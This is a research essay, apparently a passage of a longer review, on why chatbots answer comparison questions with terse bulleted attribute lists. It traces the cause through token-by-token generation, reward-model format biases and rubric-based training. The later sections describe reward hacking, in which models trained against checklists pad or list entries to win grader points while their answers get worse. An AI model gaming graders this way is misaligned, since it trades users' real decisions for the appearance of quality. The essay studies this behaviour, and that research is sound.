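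Reasoning may also come too late to change the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a small model, Qwen3-4B, after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Its answer changed on only 32% of questions. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average. The questions included multiple-choice and maths problems, where reasoning sometimes helped, and tasks that involved choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed.

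Order probably matters when the model has to build the answer from intermediate results, but makes little difference when it can recognise the answer straight away. Comparisons can be of either kind. Most models can recall that a heat pump costs more to install than a boiler, but a model has to calculate whether it costs less to run.

The example closest to a comparison request is a trick question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got it right all 100 times when a short prompt told it to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action. Jo then added the same instructions to an interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long and told the model to lead with specifics. With two versions of that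 prompt, the model scored 0 and 6 out of 20. One answer began "Short answer: Walk." and then explained that the car needed to be at the car wash.

Jo blames the order, and that answer does look as if the model had to continue from a poor opening. But the longer prompt also gave the model a persona, a user profile and many other rules, any of which could have contributed to the problem. Hidden reasoning was also off, so a current chatbot with it on might do better.

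If anything, the inability to revise is a reason to avoid short, confident entries. "Running cost: lower" gives the verdict before its condition, whereas the prose version starts with the condition, insulation. A list can start there too. A model that chose the safest order for writing left to right would put conditions before conclusions, and it could do that in either prose or bullets.

### How the first few words settle the form

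Because a model writes from left to right, the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. After "Here are the main differences:" and a "1", almost any model will continue with a numbered list, even if it would have written prose after "It depends on your insulation".

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much chat training changes each choice of token. They took answers written by chat-trained models and compared each token with the base model's predictions from the same preceding text. With Llama 2, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In all three pairs of models they tested, only 5% to 7% of the chat model's tokens were unlikely choices for the base model.

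Most of those tokens were stylistic, and the differences were largest near the start of the answer. They included "Here", as in "Here are some", "including" before a colon, and "1" before a full stop. Lin and colleagues say these often lead to lists. These were small models from 2023, and chat training has changed a lot since.

The high level of agreement doesn't show that the base model would have written a list by itself, because at each position it was continuing text that the chat model had written. Once that text contained two bullets, both models would naturally predict a third. The figures still suggest that chat training could change the layout of a whole answer by changing a few early tokens.

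Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Lin and colleagues put three example answers before each request to a base model. The examples acknowledged the question, went through items or steps in detail, and closed with a summary. In the team's tests, two strong base models prompted this way matched or beat their chat-trained versions.

Chat training also leaves fewer alternatives open. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. For a single choice between tokens with probabilities *p*ᵢ, it is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ). For a whole answer, the exponent is averaged over all the steps. Two tokens at 50% each give a branching factor of 2, tokens at 60% and 40% give 1.96, and tokens at 95% and 5% give about 1.2.

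Chat training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of the base model's. The cut could be larger at the start of an answer, in one case from 12 to 1.2. The factor also tended to fall as an answer went on, in base and chat models alike. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the model's own text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued, which suggests that the text a model has just written narrows its options for what comes next. This narrowing is a consequence of writing from left to right, and it would help keep a list going once one has begun.

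"Nudging" experiments test whether a few tokens are enough to cause the change. In the original method, from *Nudging* (2024), a large base model writes the answer, and a small chat-trained model supplies tokens wherever the large one assigns no next token a high probability. The small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens. With these tokens, base models 7 to 14 times its size performed about as well as their own chat-trained versions.

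In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to study the branching factor. They had an 8-billion-parameter chat model supply single words when a 70-billion-parameter base model was unsure, which happened mostly early in the answer. The base model's branching factor fell, as it does after chat training. They infer that chat training mainly steers a model onto paths already in the base model.

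If this is right, the attribute list is probably one of those paths. But the branching factor measures only how predictable the text is, so a model that answered every question with the same style of paragraph would also score low. A more direct experiment would give a base model a set of comparison questions, start half of the answers with "Here are the main differences" and the other half with "It depends on", and count the lists that follow each opening.

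The way the software picks tokens can exaggerate an early preference. Suppose a model gives "Here" a 60% probability of being the first token and "It" a 40% probability, and "Here" always leads to a list while "It" always leads to prose. If the software picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, 60% of the answers will be lists. If it always picks the most likely token, all of them will be. Many systems use a setting called temperature to get a result in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results, so 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the answers will be lists.

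Always taking the most likely token can produce a list every time, even when prose is more likely overall. Suppose 40% of answers would be lists, all opening with "Here", and 60% would be prose, split evenly among six other openings at 10% each. "Here" is then the most likely first token, so every answer will be a list. Lists may well have this advantage, since there are fewer stock ways to introduce a list than to begin an explanation.

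These odds are invented, though, and the exaggeration matters most when the model is undecided. Yang and colleagues found that the method of picking tokens makes little difference in chat-trained models, because they have few plausible tokens to pick from. If a model opens with "Here" 95% of the time, always taking the likeliest token raises that only to 100%. Most of the preference must then come from the probabilities themselves.

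### Why the easier form need not win

The main objection to blaming attribute lists on writing one token at a time is that chatbots also write essays, short stories and legal arguments that way. The same chatbot will answer one request with bullets and another with a connected paragraph.

The formula shows why this is possible. It is a general rule of probability that holds for any mixture of texts, and it contains no term for how hard a sentence will be to finish. If the tokens that open a list have a combined probability of 10%, and the later tokens have probabilities to match, a model sampling one token at a time will answer comparisons with prose nine times out of ten.

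Sampling doesn't favor the easier form either. If a model gives "unless" a probability of 30%, the software will pick it 30% of the time, even if the model then writes the rest of the sentence badly. A model that is bad at looking ahead should therefore write prose badly, but not necessarily less often. A base model learns from human text how often people write "unless", whether or not it can finish the sentence as well as they do.

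Difficulty can still have an effect through training. Suppose a model writes lists and paragraphs equally often, and 10% of its lists and 30% of its paragraphs contain a serious mistake. Its developers discard the answers with mistakes and train the model to imitate the rest. Of every 100 answers, 45 lists and 35 paragraphs remain, so lists make up 56% of the remaining answers. If the error rates stay the same, a second round raises that share to 62%. The model ends up writing more lists because its paragraphs contain serious mistakes more often, even though nobody in this example prefers lists.

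That version of the argument is plausible, but it means that left-to-right writing leads to lists only through what chat training rewards. It also implies that training should favor lists less as models get better at prose, unless graders like lists for some other reason.

A cleaner test of writing order would be to train a left-to-right model and a diffusion model on the same example answers, then count the lists each one writes when asked comparison questions. If writing order were an important cause of the lists, the diffusion model should write fewer. Both Yu and colleagues and Devasier compared the two kinds of model only on accuracy, and the models they used differed in training as well as writing order.

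## What human raters and automatic graders reward

If models made more mistakes in paragraphs than in lists, chat training would favour lists even if nobody liked them. A direct preference for lists would be a simpler explanation. That preference could be slight, because training can turn it into a firm habit.

### From a slight preference to a habit

The preferences usually come from pairs. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give every answer a score, *r*, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

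*P*(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores predict a 50% chance for each answer. A lead of 0.2 predicts 55%, and a lead of 1 predicts 73%.

Oprea and Bâra explain in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) that a person choosing between answers may weigh correctness, clarity and tone, but the reward model is trained only on which answer won. If winning answers contain lists slightly more often than losing ones, the reward model can improve its predictions by scoring any answer with a list slightly higher.

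In the last step, training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the assistant close to the model it started as. If *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives an answer *y*, and η is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ η)

Suppose people choose a list over an equally good paragraph 55% of the time, which gives the list a reward advantage of about 0.2. If η, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. A model that wrote lists in half its answers before training would then write them in 88%. Real training moves in the same direction but usually stops short of this point.

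The same formula also amplifies a preference for correct answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that models exploit format more because it is easier to change than quality. A model that already writes both lists and paragraphs produces plenty of examples of each during training, and changing the first few words of an answer is often enough to switch between them. If the model gets the running cost of a heat pump right in only one answer out of fifty, training has far fewer correct answers to reinforce.

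### The same answer with and without a list

Zhang and colleagues measured this preference in seven automatic graders. They had seven small chat models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. They then paired answers that contained a particular pattern, such as a list or bold text, with otherwise identical copies that lacked it, making 200 pairs for each pattern. A grader that ignored the pattern would choose each version about half the time.

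| Grader | Chose the list version | Chose the bold version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 97% |
| Skywork-Critic | 88.75% | 99.25% |
| OffsetBias | 84% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.75% | 89.5% |
| FsfairX | 68.5% | 95.5% |
| ArmoRM | 50.5% | 98% |
| Zephyr | 50% | 37.5% |

A tie counts as half a win here. The paper also gives a breakdown of wins, ties and losses, which doesn't match two of the list figures. For GPT-4 Turbo, the breakdown is 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses, which comes to 71%, and for Zephyr it gives 82% instead of 50%. GPT-4 Turbo favoured lists on either figure, though in the breakdown it rated most pairs as ties and hardly ever chose the version without the list.

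OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases. A preference for lists wasn't one of them, and it rose from 68.5% to 84% after the retraining. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately and then combines the scores, showed no preference for lists but nearly always chose bold text.

These pairs vary the layout but not the terseness or the missing reasoning. Removing a list's bullets leaves the same separate entries but makes them harder to tell apart, so a grader could have a good reason to choose the bulleted version.

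One of the paper's examples comes closer to comparing a list with prose. Two models were asked what the last word uttered at the end of the world would be. One gave five imagined scenarios, and the other discussed religion and literature in paragraphs. GPT-4 chose the paragraphs at first, but switched to the scenarios after the researchers added numbers and bold labels to them. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

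### What training on the preference does

To see how a reward model learns to prefer lists, Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the list version of a matched pair 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the list version always won. The rate rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs at most), 77.5% at 0.7%, and 79.5% at 1.4%.

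The first hundred pairs probably had such a large effect because nothing else in the data contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, lists appear in both winning and losing answers, so a hundred pairs would have less effect.

The team then used three methods to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters against reward models that gave higher scores to lists and bold text. The Llama model had previously been trained only to imitate example answers. Offline DPO (direct preference optimisation) collects the model's answers once and trains it to favour the highest-scoring ones over the lowest. Iterative DPO repeats this with fresh answers, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) scores new answers throughout training.

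| Model | Answers with a list | Win rate judged by GPT-4, adjusted for length | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| Another team's iterative DPO | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Another team's PPO | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

The last two rows may be the most informative. Other teams trained these models from the same starting point, on larger sets of preference data and without adding any pairs to favour lists. Their list rates still rose to 48.7% and 57.4%, so ordinary preference data can double the number of lists. Qiu and colleagues' figures for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 did not settle whether preference training makes models use more lists or fewer, but in this model, at least, it led to more.

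GPT-4's verdicts also became much more favourable, while the maths scores moved by only a few points in either direction. That would make sense if much of the gain was in style, although maths problems are a poor test of advice about heating.

In another experiment, the team started from the chat-trained version of Llama 3, which already used many lists. Its list use rose even when they trained it with the reward model that had scored 51% on the matched pairs. Lists can therefore become more common without a direct preference for them, perhaps because they tend to appear in answers that are longer or score well for other reasons.

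Selecting answers by score has a similar effect without further training. When the team had the chat-trained model write several answers to each request and kept the highest-scoring one, the share of answers with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### What people choose

The graders in those matched pairs were all machines. Zhang and colleagues' evidence about people came from ordinary Chatbot Arena votes. The winning answers there contained more lists, but they were also longer, averaging 192 words to the losers' 160, so a preference for longer answers could explain the result.

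*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and reward models judge matched pairs of answers. For each of 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to be "more structured", and then rewrote that version to be plainer. Three paid participants judged each pair. Four reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time on average, and a majority of the three participants chose it about as often.

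That is much stronger evidence that people like structured answers than the ordinary votes are. But the paper prints the wrong prompt for the second rewrite, a prompt about removing flattery, so it isn't clear how the plainer versions were made. The questions also covered all kinds of topics, and the study doesn't report separate results for comparison questions.

In the human preference data used to train these reward models, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. This figure is probably lower because ordinary pairs also differ in accuracy, length and other ways.

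Another part of the study comes closer to testing for missing reasoning. GPT-4o rewrote answers about language research to touch briefly on many aspects of the topic, then rewrote those versions, at about the same length, to explain one aspect in depth. The reward models chose the broad version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. In the published example, the reward model preferred the broad answer, a series of labelled entries such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", while people preferred the in-depth one.

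So people may like the layout of an attribute list without liking the thin coverage that often comes with it. But the judges for this part of the study were three of the researchers, who knew what it was testing. Homeowners asking about boilers might choose differently.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Ordinary votes are less controlled, but there are many more of them, and the person voting wrote the question. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind Chatbot Arena adjusts its rankings for style. The usual method predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models. The adjusted method also uses the differences in length and formatting between their answers. For lists, it subtracts one answer's count from the other's, divides by their total, and puts the result on a common scale. Ten lists against five therefore gets the same value as two against one.

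Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the analysis in April 2025 with added controls for emoji and emotional tone.

| Analysis | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, formatting only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 2024, length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 2025, with emoji and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

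These coefficients can be read as differences in score. Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit advantage in lists raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.8%, and a one-unit advantage in length raises it to 56.2%. When length is left out of the analysis, the estimated effect of lists is more than three times as large.

Adjusting for both length and formatting changed some rankings considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for length alone only moved GPT-4o-mini to 8th and Claude 3 Opus to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved them to 11th and 8th. Grok-2-mini fell to 15th with either adjustment alone. Formatting therefore affects some models' rankings a good deal, although adjusting for it alone also removes some of the effect of length.

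A preference for long answers poorly explains entries as short as "Running cost: lower", because it would encourage a model to add more entries or write longer descriptions. The votes may help explain why chatbots use bullets, but some attribute lists are probably terse for other reasons, such as instructions to be brief.

The small coefficient for lists and the roughly 90% preference in the matched pairs measure different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The matched pairs show what people choose when little besides structure differs, whereas Arena voters compare answers that may also make different factual claims. If long answers tend to contain lists, the analysis may also attribute part of the effect of lists to length.

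Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found similar preferences on a chat service that occasionally asks users to choose between two answers mid-conversation. Users favoured longer answers and more formatting. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text and tended to rank lower. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from 9th place to 5th.

Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI doubts that anyone likes waiting, and suggests that users associate a long wait with careful work or that the analysis omits another factor. Findings about formatting need the same caution, because if the models that write better answers also use more lists, an analysis will attribute some of users' preference for those answers to the lists.

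### Reward models since 2024

Developers can remove a reward model's preference for lists with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one that absorbed the effect of list counts. The model then chose the list version 54% of the time, down from 92.5%, and was no less accurate on most tests. Deleting every pair with a list or bold text worked less well because it discarded 57% of the data.

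*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also gives 92.5% for a standard reward model and close to 50% for corrected ones. The 92.5% is not good evidence about newer reward models because it is identical to the 2024 figure, and because pairs mislabelled in favour of lists were deliberately included in the training data.

*SteerRM* (2026) found that several reward models represent formatting in similar ways in their early layers. One feature responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. An AI model that examined text triggering this feature described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". The triggers include property adverts with selling points, such as new central heating, in bold. Reward models may therefore detect the look of a specification sheet in their early layers, although that doesn't mean they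 reward it.

Other formatting preferences could favour lists indirectly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats a preference for many paragraphs as a bias and measures it by counting line breaks. Since every bullet begins on a new line, a reward model that gives higher scores to text with more line breaks would also tend to give higher scores to lists.

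Researchers now test reward models on cases where formatting and quality conflict. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses RM-Bench, which has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. In the hard cases, the correct answer is in the plainer style. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test made from real Chatbot Arena votes. In each vote, the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. People therefore don't always prefer the more elaborate answer, and a reward model that always did would fail this test.

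### A scoring scheme for comparisons

The research closest to comparison requests is a scoring scheme by Nikishina and colleagues, who define a well-structured answer as a short introduction, a list of named aspects with short descriptions, and a distinct final choice. Human graders used the scheme to score answers from several sources.

| Source of the answers | Average human score out of 19 |
|---|---|
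| GPT-4 answers edited by experts | 16.69 |
| GPT-4 | 15.96 |
| An older, small model writing from collected arguments | 8.04 |
| People on Yahoo Answers | 6.00 |

The scheme favors lists, so its scores can't show that lists make better comparisons. Seven of the 19 points are for structure, and another is for writing 12 to 20 sentences. The four-sentence prose answer about heating would lose that point, and others for not naming and separating its aspects, however good its advice was.

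Those eight points can't explain the whole gap of almost ten between GPT-4 and Yahoo Answers, so the Yahoo answers must also have been worse in other ways. The sample reply to a question about games consoles begins "How can you even ask this question yet?" and tells the user to come back when all three are on sale. That may have been sensible advice, but it doesn't compare the consoles. GPT-4's lead over hurried forum posts therefore doesn't show that a list would beat careful prose.

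The edited answers are also inconclusive, because the experts were improving GPT-4's lists and kept most of the text. In two of their four prompts, the researchers also told the models to use the preferred structure. GPT-4's score from human raters rose from 15.22 with a plain question to 17.24 with one of these prompts, which mainly shows that it can follow instructions.

The scheme also gives a point if the final choice follows from the majority of the arguments and from the user's main aspect, when the user named one. In the heating list, the heat pump is better on running cost, efficiency and emissions, and worse on installation cost and the need for insulation. A count favours the heat pump by three to two, but the prose answer recommended gas. Counting treats the arguments as equally important and independent, which they aren't in this example.

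In a fairer test, researchers would rewrite the GPT-4 answers as connected prose with the same facts. Graders would then score both versions on accuracy, relevance and how well they justify the choice, with no points for headings or named aspects.

### Training against checklists

Developers have begun to use this kind of scoring scheme as a reward. For each request they write a checklist, or rubric, of things a good answer should contain, and a language model checks the answer against it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the usual way of combining the results, a weighted average:

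*r* = Σ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ ÷ Σ *w*ₖ

Here *c*ₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion. Another approach is to give the grader the whole checklist and ask for a single score.

For the heating question, a checklist might award points for mentioning running cost, installation cost, emissions and insulation. The attribute list and the prose answer would both get full marks, but the prose answer would get no extra points for explaining that the running cost depends on the insulation, unless the checklist included that relation. Writing a list with one entry per criterion would be an easy way to get every point.

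Evidence suggests that checklists reward coverage at the expense of other qualities. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that graders using a checklist preferred a model after it had been trained on checklists, while graders without one preferred the model from before that training. In ratings of separate qualities, the trained model did better on completeness but worse on everything else, including overall quality.

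The criteria are part of the problem. Nearly 18% of the weight went to criteria that require a number of items, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X," and only 5% went to constraints such as not inventing eligibility rules. Graders also made mistakes on criteria with more than one part. In one case, the grader gave full credit to an answer that lacked the explicit distinction between two categories that the criterion required. A model trained on such grades could learn that it doesn't need to explain how two things differ, which is the main part of a comparison.

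Several teams have tried to fix the reward. According to *Eat Your Precision* (2026), the developers of one checklist method noticed that their model had begun to write long preambles, and added criteria against padding and digressions. *Eat Your Precision* itself also scores precision, the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and correct. It combines precision, *P*, with coverage of the checklist, *R*, using a standard formula:

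*F* = (1 + β²)*PR* ÷ (β²*P* + *R*)

A larger β gives more weight to coverage. With β at 1, an answer that covers every point but is half padding scores 0.67, while one that covers 80% of the points with no padding scores 0.89. This scoring should discourage unnecessary entries, but a list of five short, correct and necessary entries would still get a perfect score even if it didn't relate them to each other.

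*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria that an answer must meet together. A model then couldn't make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting several easy ones. But an answer still wouldn't earn credit for explaining how its points relate unless one of the criteria required it.

Checklists could also weaken the preference for lists. An item such as "Does the answer mention insulation?" can be satisfied by a bullet or a sentence. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately, and ArmoRM's lack of a list preference is consistent with that finding. Checklist training might therefore produce complete answers in prose.

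No one seems to have tested whether training a model with checklists of facts makes its answers to comparison questions more list-like or less connected. Researchers could train two copies of a model on comparison questions, one with checklists of facts and the other with checklists that also include relations, such as "says that the running cost depends on the heat pump's efficiency". They could then count the attribute lists in each copy's answers and have people judge how well each copy explains its recommendation.

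### Taste or benefit

Calling the preference for lists a bias assumes that people are wrong to have it, but they may choose lists because lists help them find what they need. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model to give structure less weight, the share of pairs on which its choice differed from people's rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With 100 pairs, that difference could be due to chance, but correcting a grader this way can move it further from what users want.

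However, judging an answer is a different task from using it. The participants in that study earned a dollar for about four minutes' work. In that time, it is easy to see that a list covers the main points but hard to notice a missing condition without already knowing the subject. Someone who uses the answer to choose a heating system may not discover the condition until the bills arrive.

People seem to reward signs of thoroughness that they haven't checked. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Users favoured answers with more citations, and in a sample of 800 conversations, citations irrelevant to the claim helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical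 mistakes.

In the Search Arena data, voters' preference for longer answers varied with the question and was less than half as strong when the user only wanted to look up a fact. A similar check for lists would take little work, since the votes already exist. If people prefer lists because lists help, the preference should be stronger when the user wants separate facts, such as the dimensions of two boilers, and weaker when the choice depends on how the facts relate. An equally strong preference for both kinds of question would suggest that people just like lists.

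An experiment in which people have to use the answer would give better evidence. Researchers could describe a house and its energy prices, then give each participant either an attribute list or connected prose with the same facts and relations. Participants would say which heating system the owner should choose and what would change that choice, then see both versions and say which they preferred. If lists led to better decisions, the graders would be right to reward them. If participants preferred lists but decided no better with them, or decided worse, training on their preferences would give them a format they like that doesn't improve their decisions and might harm them.

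## What happens when models are told to write prose

Telling a model to write prose is an easy way to test whether it writes lists by default or because it can't do otherwise. If it drops the lists when asked, they were only a default learned in training, though the test can't show which stage of training produced it.

### Essays with and without formatting

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) ran this test on twelve chat-trained models from five companies. Each model wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered only three. One prompt just asked for the essay. The other added "Write in flowing prose paragraphs only" and banned Markdown, headings, bullets, bold text and lists. Freeburg counted the banned formatting and em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. The figures below are per 1,000 words.

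| Model | Markdown, no instruction | Markdown, prose only | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 0 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 0 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 0 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 0 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 0.9 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 0 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
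| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0 | 3.53 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, only Claude Haiku 3.5 used any Markdown, at about one mark per essay, which shows that these models can write a thousand words without a list. Two of the other models used none even without the instruction, so it eliminated Markdown in nine of the ten models that had used it.

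The study doesn't show how many lists the instruction removed, because it counts bullets and headings together. A score near one could come from a title alone, and an essay with a title, five section headings and no bullets would score six, which is only slightly below the highest scores in the table.

An essay is also an easy case because the word "essay" already suggests paragraphs, whereas "compare" suggests a table. A model asked to compare two boilers in prose may therefore have a stronger tendency to use formatting. Still, a model that can write an essay about an everyday topic can probably write a paragraph about heating. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, used little or no formatting in their essays even without the instruction. Freeburg didn't use a system prompt, so this probably came from training.

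Freeburg also theorizes that the em dashes come from training on web pages full of Markdown, where dashes mark the boundaries between items. When an instruction bans bullets, the same habit would produce em dashes, which are legitimate punctuation. Em dashes were hard to suppress in GPT-4.1, which still used 3.86 per 1,000 words in a follow-up test that banned them by name.

The measurements don't establish the theory. If models used dashes in place of bullets, dashes should become more common when the bullets are removed. They rose in only two models, by no more than 0.2 per 1,000 words, which Freeburg attributes to chance. Freeburg also admits that the theory is hard to test, because it can explain both frequent and rare dashes by saying that chat training amplified or suppressed the habit. Older books in the training text, or graders who think dashes sound educated, could also explain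 the dashes.

### A base model that used more formatting

Freeburg also compared the base and chat-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, giving each ten essay topics. The base model used 28 Markdown marks in 8,186 words, or 3.4 per 1,000. The chat-trained version used 5 in 9,241 words, or 0.5 per 1,000. Chat training seems to have made formatting rarer here, the opposite of what one would expect if graders reward it. The base model's use of Markdown also counts against the idea that base models write only plain text.

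These are small numbers, and two or three essays with many headings could account for most of the 28 marks. The chat-trained version scored 1.91 in the main experiment, more than three times its score here, so the measure varies a lot between runs. Freeburg ran this comparison on compressed copies of the model, which may partly explain the difference.

The type of request may matter too. The chat-trained version of Llama 3, a closely related model, used lists in more than half of its answers to the general requests in Zhang and colleagues' study. Chat training could teach a model to write essays in paragraphs but answer questions in bullets. If it does, a base model's essays are weak evidence of how it would answer a comparison question.

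### Whether the correction holds

A ban on bullets might work on its own but fail when the user also asks for something else. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow such corrections. They had ten models answer 910 questions with no formatting instructions, and recorded which of 66 features each answer contained, such as bullets, tables or a closing summary. They then wrote 5,000 prompts, each adding three formatting demands to one of the questions.

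A demand corrects a model only if the model's first answer did not already meet it. A ban on bullets, for example, corrects a model that used them the first time but not one that wrote a paragraph. The benchmark counts a correction as holding only if the model obeys it in every prompt where it appears. If a model used bullets in its first answer and three of the prompts for that question ban them, it gets no credit for that correction if it drops its bullets in only two of the three.

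For single corrections, the success rate ranged from 54.8% for a version of Qwen3 to 80.2% for Kimi K3. When three corrections all had to hold, it ranged from 16.2% to 50.0%. The overall score, an average over sets of one, two and three corrections, ranged from 34.0% to 64.7%.

These rates understate how often the models follow corrections. Each correction appeared in about four prompts on average. If a model followed a correction 95% of the time and its failures were independent, it would get through four prompts without a mistake only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, which is about Kimi K3's score. Gao and colleagues also discarded the prompts that were easiest for models.

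Tests of Qwen3.6-27B measure the effect of a default more directly. Given one demand at a time, the model followed 86.8% of those that conflicted with its first answer and 91.3% of those that agreed with it, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. (The model can still fail a demand that agrees with its first answer by missing a detail, such as the exact number of headings.) In prompts with all three demands, the difference was 3.3 points. This model was somewhat less likely to follow demands that conflicted with its default, but it still usually followed them.

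The 133 decision-analysis questions are probably the closest to comparison requests, and their average overall score of 51.9% was in the middle of the seven kinds of task. In one failure, a model asked to compare views of mysticism in a table supplied the right columns and rows but left out the line of marks that turns them into a Markdown table. A reader could have followed the comparison, but the answer broke the required format.

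The small model Qwen3.5-9B did better with more detailed instructions. When the researchers told it to identify every demand, plan a minimal structure and check its answer, the share of prompts in which it met all three demands rose from 52.8% to 65.2%, and its overall correction score rose from 40.3% to 46.1%.

All of these figures come from single messages, with hidden reasoning switched on. Two AI graders judged the answers and agreed 87.7% of the time, and the researchers settled a sample of the disagreements. In a long conversation, a model may stop following a ban on bullets that the user set at the start. Anthropic warned in its 2025 system prompts that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", and provided for reminders.

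### What developers tell their models about lists

Anthropic has loosened its published rules on lists over the past year. In the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison dates to 15 October 2025, Anthropic told the model not to use lists in explanations or "advice-driven conversations" unless the user asked for them. Someone choosing between a heat pump and a boiler wants advice, so under that rule the model should have answered in sentences.

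Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, still had to write explanations in prose and could use unrequested lists only where they were "essential for clarity". Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, allows unrequested lists when the content is "multifaceted enough that they help with clarity". It drops the minimum length for bullets and the requirement to write explanations in prose. It calls for the minimum formatting needed and instructs the model to avoid bullets when a user asks. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in the version of 9 November, keeps only the sentence about multifaceted content.

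Nearly every comparison is multifaceted, so this wording leaves the layout to the model, which can then default to the lists its training favored. None of these formatting rules mention comparisons or tables. Breunig quotes a rule about web searches in Fable 5's prompt that did mention comparisons, suggesting five to ten tool calls for "deeper research/comparisons". Anthropic removed those numbers in Fable 5.1.

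The published rules cover only some of Claude's answers. Anthropic says they don't apply to its API, which developers use to connect their own software to the models. For current models, it publishes one version of the prompt, which is used in some chats with web search off, so a homeowner who has search on may get an answer written under different instructions.

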